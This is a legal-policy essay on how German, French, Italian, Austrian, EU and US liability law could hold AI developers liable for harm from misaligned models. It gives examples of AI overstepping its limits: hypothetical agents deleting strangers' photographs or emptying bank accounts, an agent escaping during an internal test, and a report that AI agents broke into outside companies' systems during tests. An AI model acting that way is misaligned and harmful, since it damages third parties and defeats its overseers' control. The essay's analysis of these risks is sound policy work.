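Shortly after US vice president JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's record of the file, *AI liability directive*, shows that Parliament's internal market committee thought the proposal premature and unnecessary. Critics quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* called the decision a "strategic mistake". The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Calls for an EU liability law have since revived, but for now each member state's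 own law governs negligence claims over AI.

### The case for negligence

The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ wanted to keep fault as the general rule. In its view, the typical features of AI mainly make it harder to find out what caused a harm, rather than increasing the capacity for harm, so lawmakers should change the rules of evidence and leave the grounds of liability as they are. The group wrote this in March 2023, before companies gave AI agents much freedom to act, and its premise is weaker for an agent that can delete files or move money.

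A better argument for fault-based liability is that negligence cases produce public safety standards. In the fowl-pest case, an expert suggested an ultraviolet workbench for filling large bottles, dry sterilisers, temperature and pressure gauges, and regular tests of the room for germs. The expert still thought the manufacturer had met normal requirements, but the Bundesgerichtshof disagreed and held that the improvements were neither technically nor financially excessive. Other vaccine manufacturers could learn from the judgment which precautions to take. Under strict liability, the court would not have needed to examine the manufacturer's bottling precautions.

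van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts can judge care case by case as technology changes, while regulators have to rewrite their rules. Their article concerns American law, though they expect some of its points to hold in countries such as Germany. American courts usually treat compliance with regulation as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, so a developer still has some reason to do more. Industry practice gives courts a further guide, though not a binding one: under the airbag ruling, a manufacturer can be careless even if it does what its whole industry does. Negligence also spares firms that take proper care.

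Fault-based liability works best when an expert can name the missing precaution. Experts often cannot do this for alignment, because developers have methods that make misbehaviour less common but none that reliably prevents it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many of the leading experts also have close ties to the developers. They think negligence liability may discourage developers from investigating or recording risks, because the records could later help a claimant.

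The stranger could still argue that the developer should not have released the model. The court would then have to weigh a probability of harm that nobody can estimate well against the benefits to every other user. It might rule against the release if lives were at stake, but probably not over lost photographs. If a manufacturer may sell a product despite a danger it cannot remove, the airbag ruling generally requires it to warn users of dangers they would not already know about. A developer can give such a warning without changing the model.

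The rule on untested designs also weakens the incentive for research. A developer need not use an alignment method that is still in testing. Once the developer has made the method ready for use, a court can expect it and its competitors to adopt the method if the cost is reasonable. Weil's point that American negligence law gives developers little reason to look for new safety practices therefore largely holds in Germany too.

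## Danger-based liability in German law

Under danger-based liability, a court does not have to decide whether the developer took enough care, which is the hardest question to answer about alignment. German lawmakers have used this form of liability since 1838, when Prussia made railway companies pay for accidents on their lines. But it applies only to dangers listed in a statute, and no German statute lists AI development.

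### What the injured person has to prove

Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), the keeper of a motor vehicle must pay compensation if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it. That is usually the owner, but when a car is leased for several years, the keeper is the customer rather than the leasing company. Injured people can use the number plate to trace the keeper and bring a claim.

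The harm must also come from the special danger for which the statute imposes liability. Bezzenberger (2007), in *StVG-Schema*, says the injury must express the vehicle's operating danger. German courts interpret this requirement broadly. A case outline from the Universität Augsburg lists rulings that applied the rule to a stationary car, a person who slipped after a collision, and a bite from a dog that a car had just hit. The rule did not cover a mowing machine working in a field, because the machine was not taking part in traffic.

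For animals, the special danger is their unpredictable behaviour. A dog's keeper is liable under section 833 of the Civil Code if the dog bites a visitor, but not if a vet drops the anaesthetised dog on an assistant's foot. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent that deletes a stranger's photographs because of something it learned in training, but not a server that falls on a technician.

The keeper of a car has few defences, chiefly force majeure, which Bezzenberger defines as an event wholly foreign to the vehicle's operation that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. The Universität Augsburg calls such cases extremely rare. A failed brake does not qualify, since it is part of the vehicle. Schwartz (2021) argues that cyberattacks come from outside but are becoming too common to count as extraordinary, so they probably do not qualify either. Until 2002, a keeper could also escape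 liability by showing that even an ideal driver could not have avoided the accident. That defence now applies only in disputes between the keepers of colliding vehicles.

A keeper does not have to pay if someone took the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge or fault, and pays less if the injured person was careless. The driver has no claim under the Act, which also exempts most vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h.

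Most danger-based statutes, including the one for cars, cover only personal injury and damage to property. Section 89 of the Water Resources Act is an exception. It requires a company that pollutes a river to also compensate businesses downstream for lost income. An AI law modelled on the car statute would not cover many of the losses that an AI agent is likely to cause, such as a payment to the wrong account.

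### The main statutes

The statutes differ in whom they hold liable and for how much. The caps below apply only to the danger-based claim. If the injured person can also prove fault, section 823 of the Civil Code allows an uncapped claim.

| Source of danger | Who is liable | Main defences | Cap | Compulsory cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles (§ 7 StVG) | Keeper | Force majeure; unauthorised use | €5m for death and injury, €1m for property, per accident; double for automated driving | Liability insurance |
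| Pets (§ 833 Civil Code) | Keeper | None specific to pets; for working animals, proof of proper care | None | None nationally; some states require it for dogs |
| Railways and energy plants (Liability Act, HaftPflG) | Railway company; owner of the plant or line | Force majeure, except for fallen power lines | €600,000 per person or €36,000 a year; €300,000 for property other than land | For railways, under railway law |
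| Aircraft, for harm to people and property on the ground (Air Traffic Act, LuftVG) | Keeper | Unauthorised use; not force majeure | By take-off weight, from 750,000 to 700m special drawing rights (a unit of the International Monetary Fund); €600,000 per person | Liability insurance |
| Medicines (§ 84 Medicines Act, AMG) | Company that markets the medicine | Harm did not originate in development or manufacture | €600,000 per person; €120m for all victims of one medicine | Insurance or a bank guarantee |
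| Genetic engineering (GenTG) | Operator, including a laboratory that does the work | No force majeure defence | €85m | The Act provides for it, but a government regulation must set the details |
| Environmental installations (UmweltHG) | Owner of a listed plant | Force majeure | €85m for death and injury, and €85m for property | The Act provides for it at especially hazardous plants |
| Nuclear plants (Atomic Energy Act, AtG, with the Paris Convention) | Operator alone | Almost none; even war does not exempt the operator for harm in Germany | None; €2.5bn if war or insurrection caused the accident | Up to €2.5bn |

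The caps weaken the incentive to prevent harm that exceeds them, and they are not proportionate to the danger. A dog's keeper can face unlimited liability, while a railway company that destroys a warehouse full of goods owes at most €300,000 for the goods unless the claimant proves fault.

The Medicines Act is the closest precedent for making an AI developer liable, because it targets the company that puts the product on the market. Parliament passed it in 1976, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A company must pay even if nobody could have discovered the side effect at the time. But it pays only if the harm exceeds what medical science considers acceptable or results from wrong or missing information. A company would not normally be liable for hair loss caused by a cancer drug, for example. A similar law for AI would require courts to weigh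 a model's harm against its usefulness, much as they do when they decide whether a product is defective.

The Genetic Engineering Act applies even at the research stage. If a modified organism escapes from a laboratory and makes someone ill, the laboratory must compensate that person, even if it never intended to sell anything. An equivalent AI rule would cover harm from a model that a developer was still testing.

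Nuclear law takes the opposite approach to manufacturers. The Paris Convention directs all claims to the operator and protects the companies that designed and built the reactor. The operator can generally recover money from them only if their contract allows it or an individual caused the accident on purpose. A reactor builder therefore faces little liability and responds mainly to what operators demand. This shows that danger-based liability can be very strict without putting direct pressure on the company that designed the dangerous thing.

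### The reasons for danger-based liability

The usual reasons for danger-based liability are that the liable party controls the danger and benefits from it, that some risk remains despite proper care, and that technology nobody fully understands needs to be steered. Not all of these reasons support holding the AI developer liable.

A car's keeper controls the danger the car poses by deciding when it is on the road and when it goes to the garage. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ applied the same reasoning to autonomous systems and concluded that the operator controls the danger. In its view, a manufacturer that sells a system without a defect does not create a special danger, because the operator decides whether and where to use it. The group also expected autonomous systems to prevent many accidents that human error now causes.

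This conclusion came from a 2019 study of self-driving cars and autonomous medical devices. The group left open whether it also applied to self-learning systems, because few of them were ready for the market. Control is divided differently when a developer hosts an AI model. The user chooses the task and decides which files the model can reach, while the developer can retrain or withdraw the model. The customer may also do some of the training, according to Zech. This division of control is a reason to hold the developer liable for what the model learned during its original training, and the user liable for giving it access it did not need.

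**Benefit.** One reason for strict liability is that whoever profits from a danger should bear its costs. This gives little guidance for AI, because the developer and the user both benefit, the developer through fees and the user through saved labour. German law does not apply the idea consistently. A farmer whose cow injures a walker can escape liability by proving proper care, but the keeper of a pet cannot, even though it is the farmer who makes money from the animal. Parliament added this exception in 1908 to protect people who depend on animals for their living. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, describes the danger from pets as "unnecessary" by comparison. Lawmakers who considered AI essential to business could exempt it on the same grounds.

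Some danger remains no matter how carefully people behave. Mayrhofer treats uncontrollable danger as a precondition for danger-based liability and considers the risks of autonomous agents generally uncontrollable. Negligence law leaves victims to bear losses that occur despite due care, which seems unfair when someone else chose to create the risk.

Residual risk is a good reason to compensate victims, but a weaker reason to expect more alignment work, because making a firm pay for a risk that no precaution can remove only discourages the activity. Zech argues that a firm facing danger-based liability will hold back a technology it cannot yet judge to be safe, and will have a reason to improve it in the meantime. A developer can make the improvements itself, whereas a user must rely on its contract with the developer. Residual risk therefore favours developer liability only if research could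 reduce that risk.

Like Weil, Zech values strict liability because it puts developers' private knowledge to use. He adds that judges in negligence cases may overestimate how foreseeable an accident was because they know it happened, and that a regulator with too little information might have no better option than to ban a product. Danger-based liability, by contrast, leaves the firm free to release it.

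Schäfer and Ott, whose textbook on the economics of German private law Zech cites, object that liability cannot influence a firm that is unaware of the risk. Zech replies that ignorance is a matter of degree, since a firm can at least recognise that a new technology may bring new dangers. The reply works for misalignment, which developers themselves study and write about. It works less well for the size of the alignment budget, because a developer that cannot say whether the chance of its model misbehaving is one in a hundred or one in a million does not know how much prevention is worth buying. The developer is still usually better placed than the user or a court to find out, which is the strongest of the four reasons for making it liable.

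The reasons also affect who should have a claim. People in a public space cannot avoid a robot that someone else has sent there, and the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ would have no objection in principle to protecting them. It saw less need to protect people who voluntarily accept a system's risks after a proper explanation, if they have adequate claims against the manufacturer and the system has gone through a special approval procedure. On this view, the stranger who loses photographs has a better case for protection than the user who set the agent to work.

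### Why courts do not add to the list

In August 1908, a storm tore one of Count Zeppelin's airships from its moorings near Echterdingen, and the airship injured a spectator. Railway companies were already liable without fault, but no statute covered airships. In 1912, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, refused to extend the existing rules to airships. Parliament introduced danger-based liability for aircraft in 1922.

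The Bundesgerichtshof took the same position in 1971 in a case about a burst municipal water main. The statute covered gas and electricity lines but not water pipes, and the court left it to Parliament to change that. Lawyers call this deference to the legislature the enumeration principle. Parliament added pipes for liquids in 1977. As with the earlier gap, the change came too late to help the claimant.

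The rule on pets is the best candidate for an analogy to AI, because an AI agent, like a dog, can act in ways that its keeper did not intend. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ rejects the analogy because people need to be able to foresee when they will be liable without fault. The constitution is unlikely to require the legislature to introduce strict liability for AI, since fault-based liability is normally enough to fulfil the state's duty to protect people from harm.

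Mayrhofer also considers the principle broadly justified. Its drawback is that people exposed to a new danger have less protection than people exposed to an equally great old one. For a developer, the principle means that a German court will not suddenly impose danger-based liability for a model already on the market. Parliament could impose it for future harm, and there are several proposals to do so, but until then the developer has no such liability to reduce.

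Existing statutes cover some harm from AI because they apply to a dangerous thing regardless of who or what controls it. If an AI system opens the wrong valve and a gas main explodes, the owner of the gas network must pay for the damage under the Liability Act. If an AI system misroutes a train and causes an accident, the railway company must pay. In both cases the victim can sue the operator without addressing the software's role, and the operator may then seek reimbursement from the developer. None of these statutes covers harm from an AI agent that deletes files, gives dangerous medical advice or empties a bank account.

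### Automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of AI covered by an existing danger-based rule. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover cars that drive themselves in some situations but may need the driver to take over (Level 3 on the industry's scale). In 2021 it amended the Act again to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas (Level 4). In both cases the keeper remains liable without fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that a failure of the automated system does not normally count as force majeure, because it is part of the vehicle's own operating danger.

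Suppose a driverless shuttle misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow and hits her, breaking her leg. She can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without having to find out whether the cause was a badly trained model, a dirty camera or a late software update. The usual exemption for vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h does not apply while a shuttle is driving autonomously.

A human driver is liable too, unless they can show they took proper care. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away from the road but must take over promptly when the system asks. A driverless vehicle instead has a technical supervisor, who monitors it from outside and can switch it off. The supervisor is liable only if the injured person proves a culpable breach of the duty to monitor the vehicle. To make up for the missing driver, Parliament doubled the caps on the keeper's liability to €10m for death and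 injury and €2m for property damage.

Keeper liability solves most of the problems that negligence law creates for victims. But the keeper pays first, and the keeper of a driverless shuttle may be a bus company that has no influence over how its software learns. *Die Zukunft am Steuer* (Delventhal 2025) divides the risks of an AI-driven vehicle into autonomy risks, such as errors in training and later changes to the system, and networking risks, such as wrong external data and weak IT security. A bus company can install updates and keep the sensors clean, but it cannot correct errors in training.

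### What reaches the software maker

After paying the pedestrian, the insurer can try to recover the money from the vehicle's manufacturer through a recourse claim. The pedestrian had to prove only that the shuttle's operation injured her, but the insurer has to prove that the vehicle was defective or that the manufacturer breached a duty of care. The software maker therefore never faces danger-based liability, only the ordinary rules on defect and fault. If a shuttle without a defect hits someone, the insurer bears the loss.

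Proving a defect is difficult in practice. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that recourse often fails because insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty. The systems are complex, and insurers have limited access to their data. Under the Road Traffic Act, people with a claim from an accident involving a driverless vehicle can obtain the data it stored about the accident from its keeper. The data may show that the software failed to brake, but not whether the manufacturer trained or tested it badly. The revised Directive should help, since it makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases.

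The software often comes from a supplier. Hofmeister notes in *Herstellerverantwortung für Verkehrsunfälle von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Funktion* that vehicle manufacturers make only about 30% of their parts themselves. If the software is defective, the manufacturer and the supplier are both liable to the injured person, and they then divide the cost according to how far each caused the harm and what their contract provides.

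A hypothetical example shows how much of the incentive can be lost. Suppose errors in one company's driving software cause €6m of damage a year. The keepers' insurers pay all of it and recover one sixth, or €1m, from the software maker. Better training would cost €2m a year and prevent €3m of damage, so it would be worth doing. But the maker's payments would fall by only €0.5m, a quarter of the cost of the training.

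The insurers would save the other €2.5m. The maker would benefit from this only if insurers charged less to cover vehicles with the better software and keepers then paid more for those vehicles. It would need at least €1.5m of that saving to break even. That is possible, because motor insurers see many accidents involving each model and can compare it with others. A bus company buying fifty shuttles will also look at premiums more closely than a family buying one car. But an insurer needs a long enough claims record to tell good software from bad, and a new version may replace the software before that record exists.

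The result changes if the software maker operates its own robotaxis, because it is then their keeper and pays the premiums as well as the training costs. If its premiums reflect its accident record, it has a reason to spend the €2m without anyone having to prove a defect. A hosted AI model resembles the robotaxi in that its developer also runs it.

Zech warns of a related problem in networks of machines, where faulty data from a supplier can cause someone else's machine to injure a person. If the machine's keeper always pays, while the supplier escapes liability because nobody can trace the error, the supplier has little reason to be careful. An AI agent that relies on other companies' models and tools could create the same problem.

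German experience does not yet show how strong these effects are. In April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had obtained approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand. Legal scholars expect the cost of accidents to move from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers as automation spreads, but this would happen through recourse claims, which insurers have found hard to win.

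## Two routes to danger-based liability for AI: general clauses and new statutes

German courts cannot make an AI developer liable without fault or defect until Parliament passes a statute. Courts in France, Italy and Austria have more freedom, either because their codes contain a general clause or because judges may extend existing statutes to new dangers. The alternative is legislation, and EU lawmakers have discussed drafts since 2020.

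### France: things in a person's keeping

Under Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people must pay for damage caused by things in their keeping. This wording dates from 1804 but had little effect until 1896, when the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, applied it to the owner of a tugboat whose boiler had exploded and killed a mechanic. In 1930, after a lorry had knocked down a girl, Lise Jand'heur, the court held that keepers cannot escape liability by proving they took care. The main defence is an outside event that the keeper could neither foresee nor resist. The thing does not have to be dangerous, so the rule is broader than German danger-based liability. The French rule also has no cap on liability and covers pure economic loss.

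It is uncertain whether software counts as a thing. A delivery robot clearly does, but an AI model on a distant server has no physical form of its own. The French justice ministry's 2017 draft reform of liability law would have limited the rule to tangible things, which suggests that the current wording might also cover intangible ones. The victim must also show that the thing played an active part in the harm. Courts presume this when a moving object hits someone. Otherwise the victim generally must show that the thing was in an abnormal position or condition, which for an AI model is close to proving a defect.

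The developer may not be the keeper either. In 1941, the Cour de cassation ruled that a doctor whose stolen car had killed a postman was no longer the car's keeper, because the thief had taken over its use, direction and control. A company that sets an AI agent to work on its server decides what the agent does and which files it can reach, so the company looks like the keeper. But the developer can retrain the model or switch it off, so a similar argument could be made against the developer, whose only reply would be to point to the company's control.

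A 1956 French case about exploding oxygen cylinders seemed to offer a way to hold the manufacturer liable. The court asked whether the person holding a cylinder could control its internal condition, and later courts sometimes treated the maker as keeper of a thing's structure and the user as keeper of its behaviour. That division would suit AI well. But in 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may not impose stricter liability on producers than the product liability directive does if that liability is also based on a defect. The Cour de cassation then held in 2018 that victims of an unsafe product cannot use the liability for things against its producer. The French rule is therefore more likely to apply to the business that uses an AI model, and would affect the developer mainly through prices and contracts.

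### Italy: dangerous activities

Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code applies to anyone who harms others while carrying out an activity that is dangerous in itself or because of the means used. That person must pay compensation unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. Unlike the French rule, the article concerns activities, such as a developer's training and deployment of a model, so a court does not have to decide whether software is a thing or who keeps it.

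Italian courts have applied Article 2050 to gas cylinders, fireworks and medicines, among other things. There is also a precedent for software. From 2003 to 2018, Italy's data protection code made anyone who caused damage by processing personal data liable under Article 2050. In 2016, the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest civil court, relied on this provision in a case about unauthorised transfers from an online account, where the victim had lost only money.

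Without such a link, a claimant would have to persuade the court that the developer's activity was dangerous. Courts consider how likely harm is and how severe it could be. Training a model on the developer's own servers does not usually endanger outsiders, although a test in which an agent can reach the internet might. Deployment is hard to classify because customers use the same model to draft emails and to run industrial equipment. The statutory wording on the means used may help. For example, a court could decide that tidying a server, which is not dangerous in itself, becomes dangerous when an unpredictable agent has access to other people's files.

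The defence is the part of Article 2050 that matters most for alignment. When a court cannot judge whether a developer has done enough alignment work, ordinary negligence law protects the developer. Article 2050 instead makes the developer pay unless it can show that it took all suitable measures, which gives it a reason to do the alignment work and keep records of it.

Under Article 2050, a developer owes nothing if an expert convinces the court that it used every suitable method available at the time, even if further research would have produced a better one. Italian courts apply this defence strictly, and complying with the law is not enough to satisfy it. In cases about medicines, however, they have accepted thorough testing together with an adequate warning about the side effect. If they treated AI the same way, a developer could meet part of its burden with a warning. Article 2050 therefore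 gives developers a more reliable incentive than German negligence law does to use known alignment methods, but less reason than true strict liability does to invent new ones.

### Austria: extending statutes by analogy

Austria has danger-based statutes much like Germany's, including a 1959 act on railways and motor vehicles. Unlike German courts, Austrian courts may apply them by analogy to other comparably dangerous businesses. In the German case of the burst water main, an Austrian court could have asked whether the main was as dangerous as the things the statutes already covered.

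A claimant would have to show that an AI system creates a similarly serious danger, meaning frequent or very severe harm that careful operation cannot prevent. This is plausible for an AI system that controls heavy machinery but much less so for an agent that manages files, since the 1959 act deals with death, injury and damage to property. Whoever ran the dangerous business would be liable, so a developer would be liable only if it ran the system itself.

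Under the 1959 act, the operator of a vehicle can escape liability for an unavoidable event, but not if the accident resulted from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its functions. Applied by analogy to AI, this rule would help claimants, because a developer could not escape liability by calling its own model's misbehaviour unavoidable.

All of these rules can also affect foreign developers. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so an Italian victim can generally rely on Article 2050 against an American company. The weakness of these rules is that developers can't be sure how courts will apply them to AI. Suppose the developer in the earlier €100m example thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an Italian court would classify its agent as a dangerous activity. Even if the victims would win on every other point and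 receive full payment, the developer would expect to bear only 20% of the expected harm on this ground. The €2m of alignment work pays for itself only if that share is above 50%. Legislators can announce their policy in advance, but courts cannot, because they decide cases only as they arrive, as Weil notes about common-law judges.

### The 2019 expert report and Parliament's 2020 draft

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The group considered strict liability suitable for technology that operates in non-private spaces and can typically cause significant harm, such as vehicles and drones. It thought smart home appliances would usually not qualify. An AI agent that works only with files would fit poorly, although the group wanted the destruction of data to be compensable under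 certain conditions.

The experts wanted to hold the operator liable, but they defined the term broadly. It covers both a front-end operator, who decides how to use the technology and benefits from it, and a back-end operator, who continuously shapes its features and provides essential support. If both exist, the experts would hold strictly liable whichever has more control over the risk. That could well be a developer that hosts a model and keeps updating it.

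The European Parliament adopted its own proposal for a regulation on 20 October 2020, by 626 votes to 25. Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself, so it asked the Commission to propose the draft. An annex would list the high-risk AI systems, and the Commission could update it. Operators of listed systems would be liable without fault, with force majeure as the main defence, and would have to carry insurance. The draft presumed that operators of all other AI systems were at fault unless they proved otherwise.

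Parliament borrowed the two kinds of operator from the expert group but added an exception under which product liability law, rather than the strict rule, would apply to a back-end operator that was also the producer. A developer that supplied a hosted model to a travel agency would be liable only for defects, while the agency would face strict liability if the system was on the list. But if the developer was the only operator, the strict rule would apply to it.

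The caps were also low. For a single operation of a system, an operator would owe up to €2m for death and injury and up to €1m for property damage and certain economic losses. If the hypothetical developer's €100m harm were all property damage, the developer would pay at most €1m under the draft. Cutting the probability of harm from 10% to 6% would then save the developer €40,000 in expected damages, far less than the €2m cost of the reduction. Victims could still bring other claims, such as for a defective product, but the draft by itself would have encouraged spending to prevent frequent, small accidents while adding almost no incentive to prevent rare, large ones.

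In 2022 the Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which kept fault as the basis for liability and left strict liability to a later review. A 2024 study for the European Parliament again discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. It recommended that the EU replace the proposed directive with a regulation on liability for software generally, so that the rules would be the same in every member state.

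### Zech and Teubner

Zech would place liability on whoever controls the risk. For a learning system, the maker would be liable for what the system learned before delivery, and a professional operator for how it is trained and used afterwards. Zech therefore comes closer than Parliament did to making an AI developer directly liable for misalignment. He also expects cases in which many connected systems contribute to an accident and nobody can tell who controlled what. He suggests covering these through a form of social insurance similar to Germany's scheme for workplace accidents. This would compensate victims, but a developer would gain little from making its own model safer unless its contributions to the scheme depended on the model's safety record.

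Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, considers danger-based liability the wrong model for autonomous software. In a 2018 article, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, and a 2021 book with Anna Beckers, *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the distinctive risk of such software is a wrong decision rather than the physical danger of an object. He would treat the software as the operator's assistant and make the operator pay if the software does something that would be a breach of duty. Careful selection and supervision, which excuse an employer under section 831 of the German Civil Code, would not excuse the operator.

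If an AI agent deletes a stranger's photographs, the operator pays under Teubner's proposal, because a human assistant who did the same would have been careless. The operator owes nothing if the agent deletes a file that any sensible assistant would have taken for rubbish. The court judges the model's conduct and does not need to know how the developer trained it. Of all these proposals, this test corresponds most closely to alignment. But it requires a standard of conduct for machines, which courts may find hard to set for tasks that no human could do. The operator also pays first, so a developer that sells its model to others is again affected indirectly.

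Teubner and Beckers would hold the whole enterprise liable where people and software act together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. They propose industry-financed funds for harm from interconnected systems with no identifiable culprit.

| Proposal | Trigger | Liable person | Covered loss | Cap | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019 | Technology in non-private spaces that may typically cause significant harm | Operator with more control over the risk | Mainly injury and property damage; some destruction of data | No fixed figure | Existing ones, after review |
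| Parliament, 2020 | Harm from a listed high-risk AI system | Front-end and back-end operators, with an exception for some producers | Injury, property damage and significant immaterial harm that leads to economic loss | €2m for death and injury; €1m for other loss | Force majeure |
| Zech | Harm from a learning or autonomous system | Whoever controls the risk: maker or professional operator | For the legislature to settle | For the legislature to settle | For the legislature to settle |
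| Teubner | A wrongful decision by autonomous software | Operator, as if for a human assistant | As under ordinary liability law | None specific to AI | The software's conduct met the required standard |

The choice of who is liable and the cap on liability probably affect alignment spending most. An uncapped rule that applies directly to developers would give them the strongest incentive. EU law allows member states to add liability for producers on grounds other than defect. Germany could therefore make developers liable for the danger of running an AI model, but it could not adopt its own stricter rule for defective models.

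### The debate in autumn 2026

Interest in AI liability revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. On 22 October, the Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules during a European Parliament debate on global AI governance. In the S&D Group's press release that day, *S&Ds on AI governance*, the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba said withdrawing the AI Liability Directive was a mistake and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants to go further, with a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

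Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home. The comparison supports liability for defects, which the revised Product Liability Directive already extends to software, but it does not show that a developer should pay when a model has no defect. Her proposal on testing would change more, because product liability applies only to products on the market, and an agent may escape during an internal test of a model that nobody has sold. The German Genetic Engineering Act already imposes liability for harm caused by experiments. Reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would do less to encourage investment in alignment, since a careful developer would still owe nothing.

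Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar view at a summit in Dublin the week before. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, blamed national governments for the directive's failure. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was "a big reluctance by the Council" to proceed. He said that the AI Act and the revised Directive already cover parts of the problem.

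The centre-right argument has some force on incentives. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them before anyone suffers harm. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10bn, that is €300m, far more than the caps in Parliament's 2020 draft. But the Office can fine developers only for breaching the Act, so fines, like negligence liability, give them a financial reason to comply with the rules but not to do more.

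Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, also objects that fines punish companies without compensating victims. The division is not strictly between left and right. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the 2020 draft, called during the debate for an international AI inspection regime that would include liability requirements. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, told Jahangir that Voss had also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act, in part because companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

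Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. He raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc describes his proposal as similar to van Sparrentak's. OpenAI had been more protective of developers in April 2026, when it supported an Illinois bill to limit their liability for catastrophic harm that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic backed a competing bill (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

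Altman's trigger is what a model can do. A rule based on it would be narrower than a rule for all AI and could cover a dangerous model before its release. A developer could escape the rule by training the model to be worse at hacking, which would make the public safer but would not improve the model's goals. The developer could also avoid testing whether the model met the trigger. The rule would need an outside body to measure capabilities, or a presumption that large models have the capabilities that trigger it.

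### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already have something like a general clause. They impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the usual test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The first condition resembles the German idea of residual risk, but the second has no direct equivalent in German law, where the car keeper's liability covers driving, one of the most common activities.

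Weil argues that courts could treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous. Even careful developers cannot yet ensure that such systems do what people intend, so the risk remains. He would prefer a statute, though, because it would tell developers in advance what they will owe. According to a post from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, a court deciding a negligence case about driving asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether it was reasonable to choose a heavy SUV over a lighter car. The post predicts that courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Strict liability would make the company also consider whether to build the system.

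Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, applies the doctrine to hacking by AI agents. He would let victims claim their full loss from either the company that hosts a model or the person who uses it. He admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, so it fits stolen data and lost money badly. Most German danger-based statutes have the same limit.

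The main objection to a strict liability rule for all AI is that most AI use is ordinary. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a poem endangers nobody, yet the rule would burden harmless and harmful uses alike. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He thinks negligence law can still encourage better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

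The objection is strong against a rule for every use of AI, since millions of people use chatbots, but weaker against a rule for developing the most capable models, which very few companies do. Under strict liability, a developer also pays nothing for uses that cause no damage, such as the student's harmless question, so ordinary uses add little to its costs if they are safe. But if they cause frequent minor losses that training cannot prevent, damages act like a tax on use, as in Tsoy's model.

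Several American proposals respond by narrowing the trigger. LawAI recommends strict liability for developers, and for some companies that deploy AI, when the harm comes from attacks on critical infrastructure or from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many of these cases would involve a criminal who misuses a model, so developers might respond with better security and filters rather than alignment. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must also be catastrophic:

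- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- at least $1bn in property damage.

These thresholds apply to a single event or to all harm within twelve months.

This bill almost completely resolves the objection about ordinary use, but it weakens the incentive to invest in alignment. A model that causes $900m of property damage in a year would fall below the property threshold, so ordinary law would govern its developer's liability. Smaller incidents are also the ones from which a developer can learn how often its models misbehave. A threshold based on computing operations could miss dangerous models, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation.

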